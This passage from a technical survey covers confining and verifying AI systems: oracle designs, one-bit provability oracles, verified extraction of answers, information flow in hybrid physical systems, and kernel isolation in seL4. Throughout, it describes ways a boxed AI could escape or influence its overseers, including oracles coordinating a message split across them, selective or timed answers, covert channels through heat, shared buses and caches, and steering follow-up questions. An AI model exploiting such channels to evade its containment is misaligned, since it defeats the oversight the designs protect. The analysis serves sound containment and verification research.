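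This works only if the Oracle maximizes only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of harmless answers that together lead to its release. Several Oracles could also give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but the two Oracles could each send half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which requires a question whose halves people can check separately.

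Announcing an answer can also make it true. If investors buy whichever shares the Oracle names, the Oracle is partly choosing the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They propose a second design, the counterfactual Oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

If the assumptions hold, the list keeps the Oracle confined, but it does not ensure that the answers are good. A pension fund could lose a large amount of money by following the Oracle's advice even if the Oracle never escapes. The fund depends on the reward for protection, and the reward works only if the Oracle has the goal its designers intended, which no restriction on the channel can establish. The claim that no listed answer leads to escape also depends on how people will react, so it requires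 a world model and the closure assumption.

### An oracle that emits one verified bit

A stricter proposal, the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, tries not to rely on the AI's goals at all. People choose a mathematical statement, and an AI in a sealed system looks for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. A checker inside the system outputs 1 if it receives a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the system then destroys the proof.

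If the checker works, the AI cannot get it to output a 1 for an unprovable statement, because no valid proof of that statement exists. A 0 means only that the checker did not receive a valid proof. The AI may have failed to find one, or it may have withheld one it found.

People can reduce this ambiguity by also asking about the statement's negation. Suppose a theorem could settle which of two actions is right, as in the boiler example. The AI could then only name the right action or stay silent. As long as people respond to silence by doing whatever they would have done without the AI, the expected value stays between S/2, the value of a coin toss, and S.

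Supporters of such a device argue that it is safe because the mathematics determines the answer, so the AI decides only whether to give it. Critics reply that by answering some questions and not others, an AI could still influence what people ask next, and over hundreds of questions could guide them towards a plan of its own. It might also influence them by varying how long it takes to answer.

Lampson's masking solves the timing problem. Fixing the whole list of questions in advance would stop the AI from influencing later ones, but people could not then follow up on anything they learned. Putting the same questions to several different AIs could reveal one that is withholding proofs, but this would fail if they all withheld the same ones.

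The other dispute is about usefulness. Supporters point out that a machine that settled statements on demand could advance mathematics enormously. Critics answer that researchers rarely know exactly which statement they need. In AI safety research, most of the work is finding the right definitions and the right theorems to prove. If the AI could propose theorems itself, it could again convey a lot of information to its readers.

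The critics' point seems strong for basic research but weaker where the rules are already written down. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an AI returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with a published rule. They built examples for calculating tax, applying the rules for self-driving vehicles and making recommendations transparent. Their guarantee doesn't cover free prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rule. The system releases the answer along with the proof, so the AI can still choose among compliant answers.

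### Extracting a long answer without giving the AI a choice

The same design works for any question in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP includes many design questions, such as whether a circuit of a given size can do a certain job, provided a computer can quickly test any proposed circuit.

A "no" is harder to verify, because there may be no short evidence that something doesn't exist. *Interactive proofs* can help. Suppose an AI tells a colour-blind engineer that two otherwise identical wires are different colours. The engineer hides the wires, secretly decides whether to swap them, and asks the AI whether they were swapped. If the wires were the same colour, the AI could only guess, and it would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The engineer can therefore be convinced without seeing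 the difference or trusting the AI.

A theorem of complexity theory shows that a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by exchanging messages with an untrusted prover and making private random choices. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer with unlimited time could solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

People could use verified answers to extract a complete design:

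1. Ask for the length of the shortest design that meets the specification.
2. Ask whether a design of that length begins with 0. If not, it must begin with 1.
3. Ask about the second bit in the same way, and continue to the end.

This gives a canonical answer, the alphabetically first of the shortest designs. The "no" answers must be verified, because otherwise the AI could withhold the evidence that an acceptable design begins with 0, pretend that none does, and steer people to a design it preferred.

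The AI would have less influence over a 10,000-bit design extracted in this way than over a one-bit answer about the boilers. The AI could still stop answering partway through, and nobody knows how much extra work the interactive proofs would take. The specification must also be one that a computer can check. If it leaves out something important, the design may be dangerous, though not because the AI chose to make it so.

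### When a limit in bits is enough

A limit in bits restricts how precisely an AI can choose outcomes, since a one-bit answer can bring about at most two outcomes in any given situation. The limit also prevents the AI from sending a long plan or program. A 10-kilobyte program is 80,000 bits, which would take about nine years to send at one yes-or-no answer an hour.

A limit on the number of bits an AI can output doesn't stop it from pointing to something that already exists. If the reader has a numbered list of a billion documents, 30 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. If the reader has two plans and one is disastrous, a single bit is enough to select the disastrous one.

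A limit in bits is therefore enough when every permitted answer is known in advance to be acceptable in any situation that might arise. A designer can test this by imagining that an enemy picks the answer. The example of the faulty boilers fails this test because either answer might leave the dangerous one running. If the AI instead only chooses which of two replacement models to buy, and engineers have approved both as safe in any weather, the worst it can do is pick the one that costs more to run.

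The designer also has to apply the test to sequences. A boiler may tolerate both "on" and "off" but break if it switches between them every minute.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

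VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. The National Security Agency (NSA) disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

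Saying that a new attack exists takes one bit, and the laboratories released that bit. They did not say which system was affected, which would also have taken only a few bits. Today's main public-key systems rest on three mathematical problems: factoring, discrete logarithms in finite fields, and discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Naming one of the three takes 1.6 bits, and naming any combination of them takes 2.8. Three days later, Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relayed a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography.

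Those few bits could be very valuable. An attacker who can run only one research programme learns which problem to work on, and a bank learns which systems to replace first. Each faces a very high-stakes version of the boiler problem, and the same answer helps both. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Investors also reacted. Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low after the NSA issued a public warning.

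Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that AI found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and notes that neither affected any system in use. The difference in secrecy seems to reflect the stakes rather than the length of the findings.

An attacker who knows only that an attack exists still has to find it. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, stresses the gap between a publishable result and one that breaks real traffic.

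An earlier case suggests that this may not take long. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google's researchers showed that they had an unusually efficient quantum circuit for a key step in attacking bitcoin's elliptic curve, requiring at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits. They kept the circuit secret and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing why. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the aim was to let others verify the danger "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

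About two months later, Schrottenloher (2026) published a similar circuit in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with 1,192 qubits and slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney, who found the original improvement at Google, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, and that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem. But Gidney also says that Google's earlier papers contained the key ideas, so we can't tell from this case what the announcement contributed by itself.

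It is also unclear whether something similar happened in late 2026. Tangermann relays that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. The joint statement says only that the companies found weaknesses separately, so OpenAI may or may not have known there was a weakness to find.

Google's proof also had a faulty checker. The security firm Trail of Bits describes in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) how it forged proofs that the checker accepted. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, one of them was for an attack that used none of the logical operations it would need. Google fixed the fault in April. A provability oracle with a similar fault could output a 1 for a false statement, and because the oracle destroys the proof, nobody could go back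 and find the mistake.

Even with a perfect checker, a provability oracle could cause the same trouble as the announcements of 2026. Suppose somebody asks it whether there is an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that takes fewer than a given number of steps. The AI supplies an attack, and the checker confirms that it works, outputs 1 and destroys the attack. The AI couldn't lie or choose its wording, but everyone who sees the answer now knows that there is an attack to find. The operators would therefore have to vet the questions as well as the proofs.

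## Information flow through physical control systems

When an AI output controls machinery, its influence can travel as heat, motion or electric current as well as data. For example, if an AI controls the heating in one flat, a proof about how it can affect the temperature next door needs a model of the wall between the flats. Such proofs usually model the system as a *hybrid system*, which combines discrete computer steps with continuous changes that follow differential equations.

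### Hybrid programs

*Hybrid programs* are a notation for such systems, with seven constructs:

| Construct | What it does |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | sets x to any number at all |
| ?P | lets the run continue only if P is true |
| x′ = e & P | changes x at the rate e, for any length of time during which P stays true |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
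| α* | runs α any number of times |

A model of a controlled machine usually has the form (ctrl; plant)*. The controller acts, the physical world evolves for a while, and the two steps repeat. For the two flats, with time in hours, the program might be

```
( s := *;  ?(15 ≤ s ≤ 22.5);  t := 0;
  { A′ = 2(s − A),
    B′ = 0.02(A − B) − 0.08(B − O) + q,
    t′ = 1   &   t ≤ 1 } )*
```

Here s is the AI's set-point, A and B are the temperatures of the two flats, and O is the temperature outdoors. A moves towards s. B gains 0.02 °C an hour through the wall for each degree that A is warmer than B, and loses 0.08 °C an hour for each degree that O is colder than B. B's own radiators add q. The clock t makes the controller act at least once an hour.

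Because s can be any number in the range, a proof about this program covers anything the AI might choose. The differential equations can stop at any point within the hour, so the proof also covers every moment between one set-point and the next.

### Comparing runs in continuous time

Bohrer and Platzer (2018), in *A Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid-Dynamic Information Flow*, gave the first information-flow proof for a hybrid system. They proved nondeducibility, meaning that an observer can never rule out any value of the secret. Strict noninterference is rarely achievable for hybrid programs, since two runs with the same secret can differ because one lasted longer. Bohrer and Platzer consider nondeducibility the strongest property that many nondeterministic systems can have.

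Write R(i, j) if states i and j look the same to the observer. A program α is secure if the following holds for all states i₁, i₂ and o₁:

if R(i₁, i₂) and α can lead from i₁ to o₁, then α can lead from i₂ to some o₂ with R(o₁, o₂).

The observer's view can include the clock and the exact values of physical quantities. If it includes the clock, the second run has to take exactly as long as the first.

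Bohrer and Platzer ask whether someone watching the grid can detect the fuel level of a diesel generator. In their small model, the generator burns fuel at a rate p and the energy it has delivered rises at the same rate. If the observer sees that 10 units have reached the grid, the generator must have started with at least 10 units of fuel. A generator that started with 5 could not have produced this reading, so the model isn't secure. The observer can infer this minimum from the conservation of energy, even though no line of the program copies the fuel level to the grid.

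An existing logic for hybrid programs, *differential dynamic logic*, can express statements about the runs of one program, such as "after every run, A is below 23 °C". It has no direct way to compare states from different runs. Bohrer and Platzer's logic, dHL, lets a formula give a state a name, return to it later, and compare the values of variables in two named states. In dHL, the definition of security becomes

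∀i₁, i₂, o₁ ( @i₁⟨α⟩o₁ ∧ R(i₁, i₂) → @i₂⟨α⟩↓o₂ R(o₁, o₂) ).

The symbol @i₁ means "in state i₁", ⟨α⟩ means "some run of α leads to", and ↓o₂ gives the name o₂ to the state the run reaches.

Bohrer and Platzer proved that the rules of dHL are sound. Some work much like unwinding. For instance, if one pass through a loop preserves a relation between two runs, any number of passes will too. An analyst could instead translate most concrete dHL statements into the older logic by giving each state its own copy of every variable, as in self-composition. But this can make a formula quadratically longer, and Bohrer and Platzer argue that it also makes proofs harder for people to follow.

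### A leak in a smart grid

Their main example is FREEDM, a design for a local electricity grid that trades power with the main grid. The model has two transformers. Each one serves a household with its own renewable source and battery. Every time the controller runs, it does the following:

1. It calculates each household's net demand, which is what the household uses minus what it generates and what its transformer already supplies.
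2. If one household has a surplus and the other has a large shortage, it starts moving power from the first to the second.
3. It stores any remaining surplus in the household's battery, or sells it to the main grid if the battery is full.
4. It meets any remaining shortage from the battery, or buys power from the main grid if the battery is empty.

The observer sees the time and the flow of power to or from the main grid. The battery levels are secret.

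Suppose both batteries are half full. The controller then uses them whatever the households' demands are, so the flow is zero immediately after it runs. If a battery is full and its household has a surplus, the surplus goes to the main grid. An observer who sees a non-zero flow at that moment can therefore rule out that both batteries are half full, which violates nondeducibility. The direction of the flow reveals more, because in the program that Bohrer and Platzer print, selling power means that some battery is full and buying it means that some battery is empty. They describe the reverse in their text, but the leak exists in either case.

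This could help a saboteur, because highly charged batteries are more prone to thermal runaway, in which they overheat and can explode. An earlier model of FREEDM did not capture the leak. It represented the grid as a sequence of events and excluded the time and exact physical quantities from what attackers could observe.

### Hiding the batteries with an arbitrary choice

The revised controller may trade with the main grid even when the battery would suffice. Bohrer and Platzer prove that an observer cannot then deduce anything about the battery levels from the time and the flow.

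The proof has to show that any reading could have come from any battery levels. Suppose the observer sees a flow of 3 units at noon. The model lets the households' use and generation take any non-negative values, so there is a run in which one household has a net demand of 3, the other has a net demand of 0, and the controller exchanges power only with the main grid. This run doesn't use the batteries, so it is possible whatever their levels are.

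The proof also shows that the part of the controller that moves power between households doesn't need the extra choice and can stay deterministic. This is useful because random behaviour tends to make a controller less efficient.

But an engineer can easily lose the guarantee when building the real controller. The revised design permits a controller that always uses the battery when it can, and that controller has the original leak. Bohrer and Platzer suggest making the choice at random, but nondeducibility doesn't account for probabilities, as the example of the door with the rare random bit showed. It would still hold if the controller sold a surplus only 1% of the time when the battery wasn't full, although a sale would then be strong evidence of a full battery.

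The definition also compares only what the observer sees at the end of each run. Since a run can end at any time, the theorem covers a single reading at any moment, but not a recording over time. For example, a flow that falls steadily to 3 units by noon and one that stays at 3 units all morning give the same reading at noon, but an observer who recorded the flow all morning could tell them apart.

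### Untrusted values inside the control loop

For an AI output, the question is whether an untrusted value can affect a protected one. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, study this question for sensors that an attacker has taken over. They give each sensor reading its own variable, separate from the physical quantity it measures. In a working car, the controller begins each step with

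`v_sensed := v_physical`

and an attack replaces this with `v_sensed := *`. The AI's set-point in the heating program already has this form, so methods for analysing compromised sensors also apply to AI outputs.

Xiang and colleagues define two properties. *Robust safety* means that if the system is safe without a given attack, it is also safe with the attack. *Robustness of high-integrity state* is closer to noninterference and means that the attack doesn't affect a chosen set of protected variables.

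Robust safety can be easier to analyse than safety itself. One example is MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Proving that the whole aircraft is safe is beyond current methods, so the analysis leaves its flight dynamics unspecified and covers only how the software uses its two angle sensors. The original version acted on a single sensor. In the model of Boeing's fix, the software compares the two readings and uses an angle of zero if they disagree. A compromised sensor can no longer supply a false angle, provided the other sensor works. It can still force the angle to zero by disagreeing, much as an AI can trigger a fallback by proposing something unacceptable.

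In another example, the engine, brakes and cabin heating of a car share an internal bus, much as the valve and the lock share a wireless controller. The bus carries one message per control step, either a command to the engine and brakes or a command to the heating. Heating commands can use the bus only when the car's acceleration isn't changing. Xiang and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls the cabin thermometer cannot affect the car's position, speed or acceleration.

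The proof uses a version of self-composition. Two copies of the controller run one after the other, one with a working thermometer and one with a compromised one. Then both copies' differential equations run side by side for the same length of time. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, confirmed that the protected variables stay equal between the two copies.

The two copies also share every choice that the attacker is assumed not to influence, such as when to brake. This sharing matters because the definition requires only that every run under attack has *some* matching run without an attack, so it has the same weakness as generalized noninterference. If the cabin thermometer operated the brakes, and the model let the real cabin temperature take any value at any time, the definition would count the brakes as robust. The proof would correctly fail if both copies had to share the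 same cabin temperatures.

The method also assumes that the attacker cannot change how often the controller runs. This assumption would be false in the building if high set-points overloaded the wireless controller and delayed its other messages.

*Automated Abstraction Refinement for Information Flow Security in Embedded Systems* (Becker-Kupczok, Ernst and Herber, 2026) presents a tool that automatically analyses timing on a shared bus in designs written in SystemC, a language for modelling hardware and software together. A checker that ignores timing will always report a leak on a shared bus, because trusted and untrusted messages both pass through it. A checker that tracks every variable may have far too many states to explore. The tool starts by tracking almost nothing and adds detail where that seems likely to reduce the number of states or rule out a suspected leak.

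The tool was tested on four small bus designs. In one, the added detail reduced the number of states from about 3.5 million to 170. The tool eventually verified all four as secure, although three produced false alarms until it tracked more variables. It could be useful for checking messages to the valve and the lock, but the bus designs contain no physical processes, so this analysis would not cover heat passing through the wall.

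### How much the AI can warm flat B

Strict noninterference between the set-point and flat B does not hold, because warming flat A always warms flat B at least slightly. A more realistic goal is to prove that the effect is small.

Consider two runs that have the same weather, the same heating in B and the same starting temperatures, but different set-points. Let a be the difference between A's temperatures in the two runs, and let b be the difference between B's. Subtracting one equation for B from the other removes O and q, which leaves

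b′ = 0.02a − 0.1b.

If A is at 22.5 °C in one run and 15 °C in the other, a is 7.5 °C. The difference b then rises until 0.1b equals 0.02 × 7.5, at b = 1.5 °C. More generally, if B gains heat from A at rate k and loses it outdoors at rate h, a lasting change in A's temperature eventually changes B's by k/(k + h) times as much. With k = 0.02 and h = 0.08, this fraction is 0.2.

For example, if it is 5 °C outdoors and B's radiators add 1 °C an hour, B settles at 17 °C when A stays at 15 °C and at 18.5 °C when A stays at 22.5 °C.

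The AI could also vary the set-point from hour to hour, but this can't push the difference above 1.5 °C. If b reached 1.5, the second term of the equation would be −0.15. The first term is at most 0.02 × 7.5 = 0.15, so b could not rise any further. The same argument works at −1.5, so *B's temperatures in any two such runs never differ by more than 1.5 °C*.

This argument considers one moment at a time, so it doesn't require solving the equation or listing the AI's strategies. It is an ordinary safety proof about two copies of the building, which existing tools for hybrid programs can check. It requires A to stay between 15 and 22.5 °C. If we know only that A stays between 15 and 23 °C, as the original safety proof established, the limit is 1.6 °C.

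Limiting how much the AI can change the temperature in B does not necessarily limit how many bits it can send there. The 16 set-points lead to 16 steady temperatures in B, 0.1 °C apart. Someone in B with a good thermometer could eventually tell which set-point the AI had chosen, so the wall can still carry all 4 bits.

### Choosing what to measure

A bound on influence needs a *metric*, a way of measuring how far apart two outcomes are. Degrees are a sensible choice for measuring the comfort of whoever lives in B, but they are less suitable if something in B reacts to a threshold, such as an alarm that goes off below 5 °C. If B is at 5.1 °C, a small change could trigger the alarm. But if B stays above 6.5 °C in one run, it stays above 5 °C in every other run with the same weather and heating, so the AI has no effect on the alarm.

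Thresholds can also invalidate the 1.5 °C limit. Suppose B's radiators switch on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. B's heating then depends on B's temperature, so it is no longer the same in both runs. A small amount of heat from A can change when the radiators switch, and after a few days B might be close to 19 °C in one run and close to 21 °C in the other. If B's heating is powerful enough to keep B between 19 and 21 °C, B's thermostat limits the difference between the runs to 2 °C.

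It also matters whether we compare the two runs at the same moment. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a system's safety margin an attack removes. In the paper's example, a machine must not exceed 105 °C. It warms by 1 °C a minute until its controller, which runs at least once a minute, finds that it is above 100 °C. The controller then cools it by 0.5 °C a minute.

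| | Range of temperatures | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sensor | 99.5 to 101 °C | 4 °C |
| Sensor wrong by up to 0.3 °C | 99.2 to 101.3 °C | 3.7 °C |

The attack leaves 92.5% of the margin. Another measure, the *forward simulation distance*, is small if every state the machine can reach under attack is close to one it can reach without the attack. Here this distance is 0.3 °C.

But the attack can make a much larger difference at a particular moment. Suppose the machine is at 100.2 °C. With an accurate sensor, the controller turns on the cooling, and a minute later the machine is at 99.7 °C. If the attacker makes the sensor read 99.9 °C, the machine warms to 101.2 °C instead. The difference is 1.5 °C, five times the forward simulation distance. The forward simulation distance is appropriate for checking whether the machine will overheat, but it doesn't measure how much the attacker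 can change the temperature at a given moment.

### Choosing a time horizon

The difference in B never exceeds 1.5 °C, but it approaches that limit slowly. If A is 7.5 °C warmer in one run than in the other, the difference in B after t hours is 1.5(1 − e^(−0.1t)) °C.

| Time | Difference in B |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14 °C |
| 10 hours | 0.95 °C |
| 24 hours | 1.36 °C |
| No time limit | less than 1.5 °C |

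An engineer who tested the building for an hour would therefore see less than a tenth of the eventual effect.

In a computer-controlled physical system, an effect may not appear during the first few steps. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa, 2017) defines a form of noninterference that requires that an attacker's inputs not affect physical variables after k control cycles. One of its examples has two water tanks that drain constantly and share one hose. An attacker who controls the second tank's sensor cannot affect the water levels until the third cycle, because the false reading has to pass through the controller and the valve first. A proof of noninterference over only two cycles would therefore be correct but would not rule out the attack.

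Rothstein Morris and colleagues also count how many different values the attacker can force a physical variable to take. This count is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't measure how far the attacker can move the variable. An attacker who can vary the amount in a tank by only a few millilitres may have hundreds of options, compared with two for an attacker who can only leave the tank empty or full. They therefore check separately whether the attacker can empty a tank or fill it completely.

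### Trusting the parameters

The limit of 1.5 °C also depends on k and h. If someone replaces part of the wall with a thin door and k doubles to 0.04, the fraction k/(k + h) rises to a third and the limit becomes 2.5 °C. If instead the landlord insulates B's outside walls and h falls to 0.03, the limit becomes 3 °C. The insulation makes B more comfortable, but it also makes B's temperature more sensitive to the AI's choices.

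An engineer who doesn't know the exact values can use the highest plausible k and the lowest plausible h. The values also have to be the same in both runs. If the tenant in B opened a window whenever the flat got too warm, h would differ between the runs because it would depend on the set-point.

The water tanks show how easily a proof can omit a condition on its parameters. The original controller refills the first tank whenever its sensor reports a low level, and refills the second only if the first doesn't need water. An attacker who controls the first sensor can report a low level forever, so the second tank gets no water and runs dry. Rothstein Morris and colleagues changed the controller to alternate between the tanks when both seem low. They argue informally that the second tank's level can then fall at most one cycle's outflow below its normal minimum.

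However, they assume only that the hose can supply at least as much water as the two tanks lose together. Suppose the first tank loses 1 litre a cycle, the second loses 3, and the hose supplies 4. Under attack, the second tank gets 4 litres every two cycles but loses 6, so it still runs dry. Their limit holds only if the hose can supply at least twice what the second tank loses.

### Small effects that grow

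The effects of old disturbances on Flat B fade. If a returned to zero, the term −0.1b would shrink any remaining difference by about 10% an hour. In a system that amplifies differences, a remaining difference could grow instead.

Suppose flat B contains equipment that gives off more heat as it gets hotter, enough to add 0.15 °C an hour for each degree that B warms. The equation becomes

b′ = 0.02a − 0.1b + 0.15b = 0.02a + 0.05b.

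The difference now grows by itself. If A is half a degree warmer in one run than in the other, the difference in B after t hours is 0.2(e^(0.05t) − 1).

| Time | Difference in B |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 °C |
| 2 days | 2.0 °C |
| 3 days | 7.1 °C |
| 4 days | 24 °C |

The wall and the immediate effect of each set-point on B are the same as before. An engineer could still prove that a half-degree change in A moves B by less than half a degree during the first day. But the model gives no limit on the change in B that holds indefinitely, even for the smallest change the AI can make.

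## Hardware, timing and the level at which a proof holds

The heating program runs on a physical computer, where its instructions take time, draw power and leave traces in parts of the chip that no programming language describes. If the AI's heating program and the lock program run on the same machine, any proof that the two are separate assumes that the operating system keeps them apart and that the chip does what its manual specifies.

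### What the seL4 proof established

seL4 is a *kernel*, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. It can divide a machine into partitions, with a policy specifying which partitions may send information to which. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel enforces such a policy. Their proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that make up the kernel, whereas earlier proofs of this kind covered hand-written models of one.

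The property is a version of nonleakage, which concerns the contents of partitions. If two states of the machine match in the lock's partition, the scheduler, and every partition that may send information to the lock, then the lock's partition must still match after any number of steps. If the policy allows no flow from heating to lock, the contents of the lock's partition can never depend on the contents of the heating partition, including any code the AI wrote. Information that the heating program has had its turn may still reach the lock program, because turns follow a fixed timetable available to every partition.

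The proof uses unwinding and took about 51 person-months. It built on an earlier 25-person-year proof that the C code matches an abstract specification of the kernel. The work also exposed channels that surprised people who had used seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears. A program could therefore give up its own permission to find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring whoever sets up the machine to keep a spare copy of each shared permission where no program can delete it.

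They list their other assumptions too:

- The compiler, the start-up code, 450 lines of assembly code and the hardware all work correctly.
- The initial configuration matches the policy.
- Only the timer can interrupt a program, so programs have to keep checking their devices for news.
- No device writes to memory by itself.
- Partitions don't communicate through outside devices.

The last of these matters a great deal in the building, because the valve and the lock are outside devices. The AI could affect the lock by overloading the wireless controller the two devices share, even if the kernel works perfectly.

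Later proofs removed some of the assumptions. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that develops seL4, reports that compilation is now proved correct on two types of processor. The seL4 Foundation reports that the confidentiality proof now extends to 64-bit Arm chips.

Correct hardware remains an assumption, and Murray and colleagues give an example of how it could fail. Suppose somebody moves seL4 to a chip with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) that the kernel never reads, and forgets to make the kernel clear them when it switches programs. One program could leave a message there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because the machine model doesn't contain those registers.

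### Why a correct implementation can be insecure

Murray and colleagues proved their property for the abstract specification and then carried it over to the C code. This isn't always possible. A program *refines* a specification if everything the program can do is something the specification allows, and refinement is the usual meaning of a "correct" implementation. But consider these three lines:

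```
specification:  lock := 0  or  lock := 1
program A:      lock := 1
program B:      if setpoint > 14 then lock := 0 else lock := 1
```

The specification allows either lock position whatever the set-point is, so it satisfies both nondeducibility and generalized noninterference. Program B refines the specification, since every run of B ends in a position that the specification allows, but in B the AI controls the lock.

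Real specifications are longer than this one, but they also leave many choices open, such as which waiting message to handle first or where in memory to put something. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number function whose specification requires only that it return an integer. A function that returned somebody's password as an integer would meet that specification. The problem seems especially serious if an AI writes the program, because the AI makes every choice that the specification leaves open. A verifier that checks only for refinement would accept both program A and program B.

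A correct compiler can turn a secure program into an insecure one because, as Barthe points out, the usual definition of compiler correctness is also based on refinement.

One solution, which Murray and colleagues used, is to specify everything an observer could see, so that no choice made during refinement can leak information. Wherever the kernel used a hidden detail of its memory to make a choice that programs could see, the choice appeared in the specification as nondeterminism, and the security proof failed there. Making the specification deterministic enough took about 23 of the 51 person-months.

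That isn't sufficient when several processors run at once, because one program can then read data while another's operation is unfinished. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel that passes messages between programs and counts the attempts to reach each one. The faulty version adds one to the counter, checks whether the policy permits the message, and subtracts one if it doesn't. A specification that treats sending as a single step omits this temporary change. But a lock program running on another processor could read the counter before the subtraction and learn that the heating program had tried to send it a forbidden message, and a series of such attempts could convey any information.

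Their method therefore matches the two levels step by step. Each step of the implementation must do one of two things:

- It changes nothing that any observer can detect.
- It corresponds to a step of the specification with the same status under the policy. The implementation's step may make a detectable difference only if the specification's step does, and the policy must either permit both or forbid both.

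If the specification is secure, an implementation that passes this test is secure too. Earlier methods for concurrent systems required complete isolation, but this one also works for policies with an intermediary, such as a checker between the AI and the valve. Sun and colleagues applied it to message passing in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. They found that two covert channels known from the single-processor version were also in the multiprocessor version, and they proved a repaired design secure. Their model doesn't include timing, and it assumes that the scheduler picks the next program arbitrarily and never on the basis of a secret.

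### Why timing was outside the proof

The machine model in the 2013 proof has no clock, only a count of timer ticks, so the proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing. Murray and colleagues name two. The kernel can't switch partitions while it is handling a request, so the heating program can delay the lock program by making a request just before its own turn ends. The programs also share *caches*, small fast memories that hold recently used data. If the heating program uses a lot of memory, it pushes the lock program's data out of the cache, which slows the lock program.

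Researchers had long excluded timing on purpose. Rushby's *Proof of Separability* (1982) began with the natural definition of isolation, that what each user sees depends only on that user's own inputs. No shared machine of the time could meet it, because users had to wait for each other. Rushby therefore weakened the definition by treating consecutive repeats of a value as one, so that 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 counts as 1, 2, 3.

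Suppose the tenant presses the unlock button, and we record the door's state once a second. With a low set-point the record is "locked, unlocked", and with a high one it is "locked" sixty times and then "unlocked". The records are the same after merging consecutive repeats, so the definition permits the delay. Rushby weakened the definition again to allow for one user crashing the machine, requiring the merged records to match only while both keep changing. A door that stayed locked forever would satisfy this version. Rushby regarded both delays and crashes as security flaws, but thought that simple kernels couldn't prevent them.

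### Time protection

*Time protection* is an attempt to bring timing back in. A kernel with this feature does three things:

1. It divides the large caches between partitions, so that programs in one can't push out another's data.
2. It resets the small caches and similar parts of the processor core whenever it switches partitions.
3. It waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. The reset takes longer when there is more to clear, so without the wait its duration would itself carry information.

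Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, proposed extending the seL4 proofs to cover these measures. But nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a chip will access memory, and manufacturers leave it unspecified so that they can improve their designs. The 2013 approach of making the specification definite was therefore not an option.

Buckley and colleagues instead track *touched addresses*, meaning every address that a program or the kernel might access during a turn. If these addresses all lie in the current partition's share of memory, accessing them in any order affects only that partition's share of the large caches and the hardware state that the kernel is about to reset. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the hardware state the next program can observe, including the time, then reveals nothing about the previous program.

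The theorem assumes that the kernel keeps within the touched addresses and switches partitions correctly, and that the hardware provides the reset and the wait. It also assumes that the order of access depends only on hardware state that the running program may observe. This last assumption is like assuming that an omitted variable doesn't vary with the AI's output, although a chip designer can at least check it against the design. Buckley and colleagues consider only one processor core, and they exclude the memory controller and physical channels such as temperature and power draw.

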